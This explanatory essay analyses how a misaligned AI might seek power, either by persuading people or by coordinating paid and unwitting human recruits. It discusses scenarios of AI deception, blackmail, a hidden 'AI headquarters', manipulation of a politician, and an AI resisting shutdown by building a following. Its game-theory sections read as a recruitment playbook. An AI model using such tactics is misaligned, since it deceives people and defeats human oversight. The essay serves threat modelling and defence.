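# One-to-one persuasion of recruits and the line between persuasion-led and coordination-led AI strategies

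## What do "persuasion-led" and "coordination-led" mean for an AI seeking power?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers who worry about such systems have described many ways one might gain power over people and their institutions, and in many of these accounts it relies on people to do much of the work. The AI might change what people believe, whether they are a large public or a few officials in the right posts. It might instead organise people whose separate jobs add up to something none of them could do alone. Researchers often don't distinguish between these two routes, and some would say they can't, since anyone who organises people must first persuade them.

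### Why an AI might need people

AI systems depend on people to run the power stations that supply their chips, replace chips that fail, and make new ones through a long industrial chain that starts in quartz mines. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined the end of this dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if, with the robots and factories it controls, it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human died. AI systems clearly lacked the abilities for this when she wrote, but she thought it more likely than not that they would gain them within ten years.

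Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars, expects a much longer wait. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, he gave a median of 50 years and a chance of under 10 percent within 20. He argued that robot hands cannot match human touch and that machines need repair after days of use, while a human body works for decades. Cotra suggested that an AI population would need thousands of people in the meantime. Lee thought tens of millions more likely, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world and many, like those at a mine in Chile, need someone on site.

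Cotra notes that AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and that they might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building the infrastructure they would need.

AIs seeking power would also have to avoid being shut down. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky notes that if AIs started to cause trouble, people could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore want what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference. A human ally can rent or buy such a place. But Karnofsky allows that AIs might not need human help. They might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to work for it, or they might already operate enough drones and other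 military equipment to defend a piece of territory.

### The two strategies

Persuasion means changing what a person believes, wants or trusts by communicating with them. It does not include changing what the person will actually receive. A persuasion-led strategy is a bid for power that works mainly by changing the beliefs or aims of people who then act separately.

The 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. Over the following month, support for the claim seems to come from everywhere. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent a lot, a think-tank report that the AI fabricated attacks the adviser's record, and constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue the adviser said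 to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the worst counterarguments available. The AI has also been right before, about an infrastructure bill that went badly after the politician dismissed its concerns. If the politician drops the adviser, the AI gets what it wanted, and the politician need never know they were part of a plan.

A coordination-led strategy is a bid for power that works mainly by getting people to perform actions that depend on one another. Cotra and Lee discuss a stark version, in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions for a society and directs people wearing cameras and earpieces to do the physical work. Someone who connects a fibre-optic cable for this system achieves nothing if nobody keeps the power on at the other end. The workers' opinions of the AI hardly matter as long as each of them does the job when it is needed.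 Their work is interdependent, meaning that one recruit's action is worth more, or is only worth taking, if others also act. A recruit is anyone an organiser wants to act for it, whether as a member, employee, contractor or partner, and may not know who the organiser is.

Both definitions contain the word "mainly", and a rough way to apply it is to ask whether a plan would still work if the people involved never heard of one another and acted in different months. The plot against the adviser would still work, but the earpiece society would not. An AI's attempt to swing an election is harder to classify. It seems closer to persuasion, even though the votes look interdependent because the AI would need a great many and a single vote achieves little without the others. Each voter can still vote without arranging anything with the rest.

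### Three scenarios that mix them

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky asks whether AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity. He assumes that the AIs share this goal and work together, and he estimates that whoever built the first human-level system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies have nowhere safe to run, so they recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and genuine promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. The AIs give these allies valuable intellectual property and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property that can serve as a headquarters. Because humans would officially own the headquarters, the authorities could find it very hard to detect. The AIs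 might also threaten political leaders, or the chief executives of companies that run many AIs, into cooperating.

By the definitions above, this leans towards coordination, because the servers, premises and money are of little use unless combined. (Karnofsky mostly uses the word for AIs acting together, which is separate from whether their recruits must act together.) But the AIs could win their allies one at a time, and the methods he lists work in different ways. Deception changes only what an ally believes, while a genuine promise or real threat changes what the ally will get, although the ally still has to believe it.

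*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI in a weaker position, nicknamed Toddler Shoggoth. It either cannot seize physical infrastructure or judges the risk of shutdown too high, and it stays at this middling level of capability for an extended period. It therefore tries to make its shutdown unwelcome to as many people as possible. It starts with people who readily adopt fanatical beliefs, which the post estimates at 25 to 30 percent of the public, based on a loose reading of history and no data. Institutions then find reasons to legitimise the movement or profit from it. People higher up the social scale follow, some out of conviction and some out of self-interest, and the AI tailors its message to each group. The post describes its argument as "very uncertain", and the scenario depends on AI capability not making a sudden leap.

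This plan is about as close to purely persuasion-led as the published scenarios come, but it still involves coordination at two points. Toddler Shoggoth considers persuading the small circle of people who run the company that houses it, but decides against this because the organisation might fracture unless all the major figures came over at essentially the same time. It avoids this interdependence by choosing a plan in which supporters can join one by one. Later, competent administration is supposed to attract followers who become administrators themselves, which makes the movement more than a collection of separate believers.

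The AI in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* could manage with far fewer converts. It helps one ambitious person take over a nation or, more realistically, backs several human proxies and gives more support to those who make progress. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte prove that a person with human abilities can take over a nation, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The essay accepts that most people with these ambitions fail, so the AI backs several proxies instead of relying on one. The essay does not predict that events will go this way, because it expects a superintelligent AI to have far quicker paths to power.

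The essay also asks whether the AI would need "vast hordes" of followers at first, when it could target the leader of an AI company instead. Such a company's models write code that runs nearly everywhere, and its chat products reach almost a billion people. This approach could count as either persuasion-led or coordination-led, because the AI would persuade one person and gain the use of an organisation whose staff already work together. A reader's comment beneath the essay describes a smaller group, for which the AI acts as a Schelling point, a focal point on which people converge without having agreed to do so. The commenter imagines five people of slightly above-average ability, with different skills, who trust one another through the AI as their shared intermediary, and thinks they would be formidable.

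### Why anyone would want to tell them apart

The distinction matters mainly for practical reasons. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* proposes that governments place AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and avoid large shared memory banks, which would help copies of one AI coordinate across departments. It also recommends that outside researchers test whether models tell the truth and publicise it loudly when they don't. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older post from the time of the language model GPT-3, suggests banning manipulative systems or attaching disclaimers to them, and giving people tools to check whether they are talking to a human.

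All of these measures act on what people hear and believe, so they would do little about someone who knowingly rents a warehouse full of servers for an AI. An investigator would look for that person in leases, payments and company records, but would probably see nothing odd in the politician's office, where the traces lie in conversations and a changed opinion. Cotra's suggestion that people watch for an AI taking steps towards greater self-sufficiency also fits the warehouse case better than the politician's.

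The two strategies may also require different abilities. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a system can learn to persuade in conversations of minutes or hours, with quick feedback on whether it worked, while acting in the world over days or years is much harder to train. Dangerous persuasion could therefore come first. Using what it called "very made-up numbers", the post gave a 15 percent chance that highly competent persuasion would arrive at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30 percent chance that a companion chatbot with the influence of an opinionated partner would arrive that early.

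Another of its guesses is that perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes that begin with a misaligned AI would involve society-wide persuasion, while almost all would involve some deception. If that is anywhere near right, an observer who catches an AI deceiving someone has learnt very little about which strategy it is using.

### The objection

Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society of people with earpieces, but he did not think that people would put up with it, and he hoped they wouldn't. Someone would have to get them to put up with it, and this is where the distinction runs into trouble. As an argument, the objection goes like this:

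1. Organising people requires recruits.
2. Recruits must be convinced before they will act.
3. To convince someone is to persuade them.
4. So persuasion lies inside coordination.

Premise 1 is close to a truism about organising, but it matters for AI only if an AI seeking power has to organise people. Karnofsky's hidden servers and military drones leave some doubt about whether it would. A first test is to look at cases where AI agents have already needed people to work for them.

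The argument depends mostly on premise 2, where the word "convinced" is ambiguous. It could mean convinced that the organiser's aims are good, or merely that the job is worth doing. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a short account of one person's experiment, uses this distinction, since you need not convince people that an act is good if you only want them to do it. One test of the premise is whether an organiser must persuade each recruit or can simply pay them. Another is the history of how revolutionary parties and religious movements won their members.

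Whether premise 3 is true depends partly on how persuasion is defined. The same account counts bribery and blackmail as the most effective forms of persuasion, which makes the premise true almost by definition. The premise is open to dispute on the narrower definition, which excludes changes in what a person will actually receive. It is also partly an empirical question, because people can agree with a speaker and then do nothing. Experiments on whether AI systems can persuade individuals to act, and not only to agree, bear on whether convincing someone in this narrower sense is enough to recruit them.

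The conclusion, step 4, makes persuasion a part of coordination, but the two strategies would be the same only if coordination contributed nothing important beyond winning people over one by one. What else it contributes is a question for organisation theory and game theory. If the distinction fails, strategies might instead be classified by reach, the number of people they approach. Whether or not the argument succeeds, anyone defending against such an AI would still need to know which observable signs separate the two strategies and who can see them.

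## Must an organiser persuade each recruit, or can it simply pay?

The objection's second premise is that recruits must be convinced before they will act. Ordinary employment seems to count against this, since an employer can fill a post by advertising a wage, and the person who takes it may have no opinion of the employer's aims. *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), by Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, was one of the first theories of why people work towards an organisation's goals, and it gives some support to both sides.

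### Barnard's two methods

Barnard wrote that an organisation can secure the efforts it needs "either by the objective inducements it provides or by changing states of mind", in a passage reprinted by Quotewise, a quotations website. He called the second method persuasion, and thought most industrial organisations rely on inducements while most patriotic and religious ones rely on persuasion.

Inducements include more than wages. Barnard lists chances for distinction, decent physical conditions and pride in workmanship, as well as things that depend on other people, such as compatible colleagues, comradeship and the feeling of taking part in larger events. If someone joins for the colleagues and finds them as pleasant as advertised, that is a real benefit and, under the narrow definition of persuasion, an incentive just like a wage.

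Barnard also believed that an organisation can rarely offer everyone enough inducements, because people want different things and their wants change. When it can't, it must change what they want or replace them with people who want what it can offer. He thought it unlikely that any organisation could exist in practice without combining inducements with persuasion.

This is probably the best support the objection has, but it is a claim about whole organisations. A company that persuades its managers and simply pays its cleaners uses both methods, and the cleaners remain unpersuaded. Barnard also used the word "persuasion" broadly enough to include coercion. The Perfect Response, a blog about communication, by contrast reserves the word for assent given without coercion or risk of retribution. When a boss "asks" an employee to work late, the blog calls it "compliance-gaining". The narrow definition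 falls between these two, since it excludes real threats but includes bluffs.

Barnard may have underrated money. In 1935 he was running New Jersey's Emergency Relief Administration when unemployed people rioted in Trenton, and he later told a Harvard audience that the episode showed recognition and dignity to be stronger motives than money and fear. Hoopes (2002), in *Managing a riot*, checked newspaper accounts from the time and found that the rioters cared more about money than Barnard had admitted. A riot over relief payments may be weak evidence about how to staff a telephone company, but Barnard himself used it to support his view of what motivates people.

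### When a recruit will join

Both of Barnard's methods fit into one simple inequality. The participation condition is the requirement that a recruit expects joining to be at least as good as the best alternative. If everything is expressed in money, the recruit joins when

w + v − c ≥ u

Here w is the pay, v is what the work is worth to the recruit apart from the pay, c is the burden on them in effort, time and risk, and u is the value of the best thing they could do instead. The term v can be negative if they find the work distasteful, and it may depend on how many others they expect to take part.

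Suppose an organiser offers a technician $200 to spend a day installing servers in a rented warehouse. The effort and travel would cost her the equivalent of $90, she has no feelings about the servers, and a job for another customer would leave her $160 better off. Joining would leave her only $110 better off, so she refuses. The table shows three ways the organiser could close the $50 gap.

| What the organiser does | Pay (w) | Value of the work (v) | Cost (c) | Joining is worth | Refusing is worth (u) |
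|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the first offer | $200 | $0 | $90 | $110 | $160 |
| Raises the pay | $250 | $0 | $90 | $160 | $160 |
| Tells her the servers will run a flood-warning system, which she values at $50 | $200 | $50 | $90 | $160 | $160 |
| Threatens a complaint that would cost her $50 of the other customer's business | $200 | $0 | $90 | $110 | $110 |

In each of the last three rows the condition barely holds, and the same servers go into the same warehouse on the same day. If the threat is real, only the flood-warning story is persuasion in the narrow sense. If the story is false, she has given up $160 for something worth $110. The threat costs her the same amount, but she knows about the loss.

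The $250 offer can influence the technician only if she has heard of it and believes it. A defender of the premise could therefore reply that the organiser is still persuading her, since it changed her beliefs by telling her about the money. But her belief reflects a real change in what she will receive, and she need not rely on the organiser's word for it.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the money and releases it when the work is done. Without escrow, if the technician thought she had only an even chance of being paid, $250 would be worth about $125 to her and she would stay with her other customer. The organiser would have to offer $500 or find some way to reassure her. With a reliable escrow she needs little reassurance, and the organiser can be a complete stranger.

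The organiser could also look for someone else. A technician whose best alternative was worth only $110 would accept the original $200. This is Barnard's remedy of replacing people, applied before anyone is hired, and it suits an organiser that can send the same offer to thousands of people at almost no cost.

### A marketplace where AI agents can hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents do roughly this. Agents can search for workers, post tasks and pay through escrow, and within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February. People or programs using the ordinary website had posted 204 of them. Of the other 99, 52 were posted using keys that let any software post listings, and 47 through the Model Context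 Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools.

Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, excluding two joke listings priced at about a million dollars each. More than a third of the listings offered less than $10. These figures cover the whole sample. Most of the listings were harmless, but some were for help with fraud, impersonation or gathering information about a target. An account connected through the agent protocol wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot body, with detailed dimensions and the positions of the camera holes, and 31 people applied.

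It is unclear how many of the 99 came from an AI acting alone. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, and some listings asked workers to send results to an address that only the poster's own computer could reach. Nobody is likely to have typed these by hand. But a person can write a script that posts 20 listings in ten minutes, and Mehta and Deshkumar accept that they cannot rule out a human operator behind the agent accounts. They call their figure of about a third a lower bound because software can also control an ordinary browser. This is a lower bound on automated posting, and an AI may have decided to commission far fewer tasks than were posted automatically.

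One listing shows how easily a reader can overestimate the AI's role. It asked someone to bring an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time, and Mehta and Deshkumar present it as a complete path from software to the physical world with no apparent human review. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes more of the listing, which asked for a cold Pepsi to be handed to David at the door of a private members' club. David was the agent's own user and presumably knew about the request. Krook describes many of the site's users as experimenters, some of them looking for something amusing to post.

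Very few of the jobs seem to have led to a hire. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and Mehta and Deshkumar put the share filled at 0.8 percent. For listings posted through the agent protocol, it was 0.3 percent. Many listings drew dozens of applications, so a shortage of willing workers does not appear to have been the obstacle. The posters mostly hired nobody. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded in any place.

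One of the two researchers applied for a small social media task, completed it and sent proof, but the application was never accepted and the researcher was never paid. The two suspect that some posters collect work from applicants this way and then disappear. Escrow doesn't prevent this if applicants do the work before anyone is hired. The researchers also acknowledge that a new market with few serious buyers would have low fill rates anyway.

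The study therefore shows that people will offer to work for a stranger for small sums without being won over to a cause, but not that AI agents have got much done by paying them. Where a poster took the work and never meant to pay, the applicants acted on a false belief, so on the narrow definition the poster did persuade them.

### Recruits who don't know what the work is for

Workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task and usually nothing about its purpose. They also can't rely on the site to identify who is asking, because 300 of the 303 listings gave the poster's type as "human", including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. One automated system posted seven listings for workers to phone an organisation and send back the results for software to collect. One of these calls was to confirm a public institution's opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a request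 like this looks harmless whatever larger plan it serves, though this one may in fact have been harmless.

Barnard had noticed something similar in ordinary companies, where he thought it desirable but not essential for the people in each unit to understand and accept the organisation's general purpose, because they could work perfectly well for their own unit's purpose. Krook compares the AI case to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan and everyone else gets instructions as they need them. He argues that a worker's criminal liability would probably depend on what the worker knew, under the innocent agent principle, which treats someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime as that person's instrument.

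An unwitting recruit is a difficult case for the premise. A technician who installs servers for an unnamed client has agreed to a day's paid work. Nobody has convinced her that the client's aims are good, because they never came up. Whether the organiser persuaded her of anything depends on how it hid the purpose. If it falsely told her that the servers were for a flood-warning system, it persuaded her by deception. If it told her only where to put the servers, it didn't change her beliefs about their purpose, and she relied on what she normally assumes about customers.

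Keeping her uninformed also saves the organiser money, because the cost term c includes only the risks she knows about. Suppose the job carries a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 fine. She accepts $250 for the day without knowing this, but would want $750 if she knew, because she would add $500 to her costs.

But this only works for some jobs. A technician who doesn't know that the servers are a secret has no reason to keep quiet about them, and might well mention the odd warehouse to a friend. She also can't use her own judgement to advance a plan she has never heard of. If the cooling fails in a way her instructions don't cover, she will do what she would do for an ordinary client, which could mean calling the landlord.

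### Where pay runs out

Krook observes that AI agents have the same capacity as chatbots to persuade, deceive and manipulate, with the added advantage that they can offer payment. For some kinds of work, payment may not be enough.

Risky work is the most obvious case where pay may not be enough. An organiser can raise a day's wage to cover a $5,000 fine, but if the technician would pay $500,000 to avoid a prison sentence, a one-in-ten chance of one adds $50,000 to the wage she needs. She would realise from such a large offer for installing servers that something was badly wrong, and she might then raise her estimate of the risk and ask for more.

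People sometimes take enormous risks for no money. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told his companion chatbot in 2021 that he intended to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and assured him that he could do it. Police later arrested him on royal grounds with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Payment would probably not have had the same effect. But Chail told the chatbot about the plan, so it strengthened an aim he already had, and nobody was trying to recruit him.

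Paying a recruit to keep a secret is difficult because the recruit can also sell it. The value of the recruit's alternative, u, then includes whatever the police, a newspaper or a rival might offer, and it probably grows as the plan becomes more serious. The organiser can't easily tell whether the recruit has already sold the secret. On RentAHuman, four listings were for someone to stand in for another person professionally, at a median of $60 an hour, and the most explicit of them required discretion at all times. That is well above most of the site's prices, but the sample is very small, and skilled work over many hours would have cost more even without the secrecy.

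A further difficulty is work whose quality the payer can't check. Suppose that a careless installation would save the technician $40 worth of effort, and that she loses her $250 if the organiser finds out. If it catches careless work one time in five, carelessness costs her $50 on average and she does the job properly. If it catches her one time in ten, carelessness costs her only $25 and she cuts corners. In general, pay keeps a self-interested worker careful only when

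p × w ≥ s

where p is the chance of being caught, w is the pay she would lose and s is what she saves by being careless. At one in ten the organiser would have to pay $400, at one in a hundred $4,000, and if it could never tell the difference then no wage would be high enough.

Several of the automated listings on RentAHuman avoided this problem by asking for things that software can check, such as the time of a phone call or a photograph with location data. An AI would find it much harder to check whether an electrical engineer had given her best advice about the warehouse's power supply. Money can buy skilled work, as it does from surgeons and lawyers, but their clients rely on professional licences and reputations, which a secret project would struggle to use. Skilled people also usually need to know what the work is for, which brings back the problems of risk and secrecy.

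An organiser can't set a separate price for each order when the work lasts for months or years. Barnard's answer was the "zone of indifference", which the management website Managers-Net explains as the range of orders that people carry out without consciously questioning the authority behind them. Incentives can widen this zone, so a wage buys a good deal of obedience in advance. But a long project will usually involve some orders outside the zone, and a recruit who works only for the money has good reason to leave for a better offer. Barnard thought leadership mattered most at roughly this point. He wanted executives to build morale and a shared purpose, so that people would keep cooperating even when it went against their own interests.

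An organiser that pays its recruits can also run out of money. Krook notes that an agent can hire people only after a user has given it card details or a login. The user may have provided these for shopping, in which case the AI didn't have to persuade anyone to finance a plan. At RentAHuman's median price, a card with a $5,000 limit would buy 200 tasks. That is enough for many phone calls but far too little for a data centre. To get a larger budget, the AI could persuade an investor to provide it, earn it or steal it.

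An organiser has alternatives to persuasion. It can look for people who already share its aims, or split a skilled job into pieces small enough to check. It can also use threats, although a blackmailed recruit has a strong motive to go to the police once the demands become worse than exposure. Still, any serious bid for power would probably include a few jobs that are simultaneously risky, secret and hard to check, and persuasion seems a likely way to fill at least some of them. Barnard's view that organisations need both incentives and persuasion may well hold for an AI's organisation too.

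### Consent without persuasion

The premise holds only in a weaker form, that every recruit must consent or be coerced. Not every recruit must be persuaded, because consent requires only that the recruit expects the offer to be at least as good as the alternative. An organiser can meet that condition by paying the recruit or by finding someone who already expects this.

With the weaker premise, the objection shows only that persuasion will often occur somewhere in a coordination-led strategy, not that it is involved each time an organiser gains a recruit. It is most likely among the people whose work is hardest to buy. In the warehouse plan, an AI might spend weeks persuading the one manager who holds the lease and knows what the servers are for, while paying twenty technicians who never learn that there is a plan.

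## What does coordination add to winning people over one by one?

Suppose every recruit an organiser needs wants the project to succeed and thinks the terms are fair. They may all still stay away, because each expects the others to. Under the participation condition, a recruit joins only if joining is at least as good as their best alternative. When the work is interdependent, the value of joining depends on how many others join, and the organiser can't settle that by talking to one recruit.

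### A game with four recruits

Four people may join a project. Each joiner gains 3 for every person who joins, themselves included, and pays a cost of 7. Anyone who stays out gets 0. If n people join, each joiner ends up with

3n − 7

| People who join | Each joiner gets | A joiner would rather | Someone outside would rather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | stay out |
| 1 | −4 | leave | stay out |
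| 2 | −1 | leave | join |
| 3 | 2 | stay | join |
| 4 | 5 | stay | – |

The only stable outcomes are that all four join or that none do. In either case, nobody would gain by changing their own decision alone. Everyone prefers that all four join, but a person who expects the others to stay at home is right to stay at home too.

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls this a coordination problem and distinguishes it from a free-rider problem, in which each person would rather leave the work to others, whatever the others do. Free riders need a new motive, such as a punishment for shirking, but each of the four recruits already wants to join if the rest will. An organiser could separately persuade each of them of the project's merits and still have nobody working on it.

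### Paying the first recruits to go first

One solution is to approach the four recruits in sequence. If each counts only on the people who have already joined, the first expects to lose 4 and needs a subsidy of 4, or very slightly more. The second would lose 1 and needs a subsidy of 1. The third gains 2 and the fourth gains 5, so neither needs a subsidy. The organiser gets all four for a total of 5.

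Economists call this "divide and conquer". Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied an organiser that makes separate deals with people whose decisions affect one another, and what changes if it can't simply steer them all to the outcome it prefers. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, a lecture on this research, describes the cheapest way to make full turnout the only stable outcome. The organiser ranks the recruits and pays each one as if only the people ranked above them will join. It can make all the offers at the same time, since the ranking only has to affect the payments.

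The same rule allows the organiser to charge people lower down the ranking. It could ask the third recruit for almost 2 and the fourth for almost 5, which would cover the subsidies and leave it about 2 ahead. If all four expected full turnout, it could charge each almost 5 and collect about 20. The organiser loses the difference of 18 entirely because the recruits doubt one another, not because they doubt the project.

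Conviction can replace a subsidy. A recruit who cares enough about the cause to value taking part by an extra 4 will go first without a subsidy. The organiser may well have to persuade this person, and perhaps a second who needs an extra 1, but the other two will follow because of the turnout.

Recruits who think ahead might need no subsidy. If they decide one after another and can see each earlier decision, the first can work out that joining will lead the second to join, and so on. But the first recruit then has to trust three other people to see what has happened and reason the same way, and the subsidy of 4 removes the need for that trust.

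The order of recruitment can also matter. Halac gives an example with two investors, one holding 10 units of capital and the other 20, who could each earn 10 percent elsewhere. The project's chance of success rises in proportion to the capital invested, and success is certain at 30 units. If the organiser treats the large investor as first in line, it must promise that investor 15 percent and the small one 10 percent, at a total cost of 4 units. If it treats the small investor as first, it must promise that investor 30 percent and the large one 10 percent, at a total cost of 5. An organiser who considered each investor separately would have no reason to prefer either order.

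A subsidy also has to be visible, because it works partly as evidence to the second recruit that the first will join. The second recruit's price falls from 4 to 1 only if they know that the first has joined, or has an offer good enough to make joining certain. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone can see the offers, but not when offers are private and recruits hold "passive beliefs", meaning that an unexpected offer doesn't change a recruit's view of what the others have received.

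### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described similar problems in groups without an organiser. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. The idea also applies to strikes, voting, migration and leaving a boring lecture.

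Everyone in the four-person game has a threshold of two others, so nobody starts. A subsidy of 4 lowers one person's threshold to zero and a subsidy of 1 lowers another's to one. The thresholds are now 0, 1, 2 and 2. One person joins, which brings in a second, and those two bring in the rest.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other rioters. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

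An opinion poll would not detect the difference, because the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Lowering the highest threshold from 99 to 50 would be a large change of mind but would add no rioters, while a much smaller change in the right person would add 99. Who the right person is depends on everyone else's thresholds, so a persuader can't find them by getting better at persuading.

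Granovetter's main argument against explaining collective behaviour by people's norms and motives alone is that the outcome also depends on how individual preferences combine. He thought knowing those motives was usually necessary but not sufficient. His model assumes that people can see how many others have joined, which is reasonable for a crowd in a public square but much less so for people who have only ever spoken to the organiser.

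### What each recruit expects of the others

The other way out of the four-person game costs the organiser no money. Suppose that a recruit thinks each of the other three will join with probability p. On average they expect 3p others, so joining is worth it when

3(1 + 3p) − 7 ≥ 0, which means p ≥ 4/9

If the recruit's estimate is 40 percent, they expect to lose 0.4 and stay out. If it is 50 percent, they expect to gain 0.5 and join unpaid. The organiser has to raise this estimate above about 44 percent, but the recruit's view of the project need not change.

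On the narrow definition, this is persuasion if the organiser only talks. If it truthfully reports that the other three have signed binding contracts, this is closer to telling the recruit about a wage, because the recruit's prospects have actually changed. Many cases will fall in between, with some people signed up and others leaning towards signing.

A belief about turnout can also be self-fulfilling. All four join if they all put the chance at 50 percent, but nobody joins if they all put it at 40 percent. An organiser that tells each of them "the others are coming" may be saying something false that becomes true because they believe it.

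How hard this is depends on what the recruits stand to lose. If the cost were 11 instead of 7, each of the four would still gain if all joined, but only by 1. Each would need to be at least 8/9 sure that each of the others would join, and the total divide-and-conquer subsidy would rise from 5 to 15. Dangerous projects are probably closer to this higher-cost case, so a casual assurance that others will join, which might be enough for a book club, is unlikely to be enough for a conspiracy.

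### Private assurances and public announcements

Suppose the organiser calls the four recruits separately and tells each to come on Monday. A recruit who completely trusts the organiser about the turnout will come, but a more cautious one will wonder whether the others got the call and whether they expect anyone else to come.

It doesn't help much if the cautious recruit learns that all the others got the call. If she believes that each of them sees only a one-in-three chance that any given person has heard, she should expect them to stay at home, because one in three is below 4/9. So she stays at home too. If the others reason as she does, nobody comes, even though everyone knows about Monday and knows that everyone else knows.

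The recruits lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Reaching this state need not take much thought. Chwe points out that two people can do it just by making eye contact when something happens. A public announcement does much the same for a crowd, because each listener gets the message and can see the others getting it.

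One of Chwe's examples is close to what a persuasive AI could do. During the 1996 US Republican primary, a company working for Bob Dole made more than ten thousand phone calls to Iowa voters, attacking a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that even if the content was identical, a person who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had, while a television viewer knows that other people are watching. Similarly, people who receive an email can see who else got it if everyone was openly copied in, but not if everyone was blind copied.

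*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports an experiment that compared private, shared, and common knowledge. Participants decided whether to make hot dogs with a butcher, which depended on the butcher choosing to make them too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 percent chose to work with the butcher when they had private information about the day's price. Just under half did when the butcher also knew the price but it was not common knowledge. About 90 percent did when the price was common knowledge, as it would be if announced over a loudspeaker.

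A recruit in the four-person game who expected the others to behave like these participants would lose 3.1 on average by joining under private information and gain 4.1 under common knowledge. At the levels of knowledge between these two, joining would roughly break even. The percentages would surely differ for a dangerous project, since the experiment was only about hot dogs. Still, nearly half is a large share of people, so an organiser that relies on private messages won't always fail.

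Adding private messages such as "she knows that you know" also does not reliably prevent coordination failure. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) argue that people can still fail to coordinate after any finite number of these layers of knowledge, because one more layer of doubt may change what they think the others know.

Common knowledge of a message doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. All four recruits could hear the same announcement together and still expect one another to ignore it. The person who gathers a crowd also doesn't always control what it does. Chwe cites Michel Foucault's account of public executions, where people summoned to watch the state's power sometimes freed the condemned man.

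Publicity is also a problem for an organiser who needs secrecy, because the police can hear a public announcement too. A small meeting may be enough to create the common knowledge that collective action needs. Chwe (1996) studied people who tell one another their thresholds through a social network, and found that cliques, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, can supply this knowledge. He also concluded that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is.

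In the four-person game, a clique of three would be enough. If three recruits meet and each can see that the other two are willing, they can expect to gain 2 each without the fourth, who will join on hearing about them. Chwe (2000), in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, generalises this, finding that a network helps coordination in exactly two ways. It informs later joiners about earlier ones, and it creates common knowledge among people who join at the same stage. An organiser can do both by first gathering a small group and then telling everyone else about it.

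### The work that begins after everyone has joined

Halac's lecture quotes the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who held that management's key role in organisations is to ensure coordination. The four-person game doesn't include this work, because joining is the only thing anyone does. In a real project, people have to do different tasks. Setting up a secret data centre in a warehouse might take one person to sign the lease, another to arrange the power, a third to install the servers and a fourth to connect them to the internet.

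If four willing recruits can each do any of these four jobs and each picks one at random, the chance that they cover all four is 24 in 256, or about 9 percent. Otherwise, at least two people choose the same job and another is left undone. More enthusiasm wouldn't prevent this, but a single list assigning each person a job would.

Timing raises a similar problem. If the gains depend on working together but the four recruits each do their month's work in a different month, each gains 3 and gives up 7, a net loss of 4. Together they lose 16, although all of them did what they agreed to do.

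The organiser must also find out whether people are working. If it can see only whether the whole project succeeds, recruits again have reason to doubt one another, this time about whether the others will work, as the economist Eyal Winter showed in 2004. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, explain his result with two workers whose tasks must both succeed. Suppose that effort costs a worker 10 and guarantees their own task, while a worker who shirks still completes it half the time. A worker who is sure the other is working will work for a success bonus of 20, but one who expects the other to shirk needs 40. To be certain that both will work, the firm has to promise about 40 to one and 20 to the other, although they are identical.

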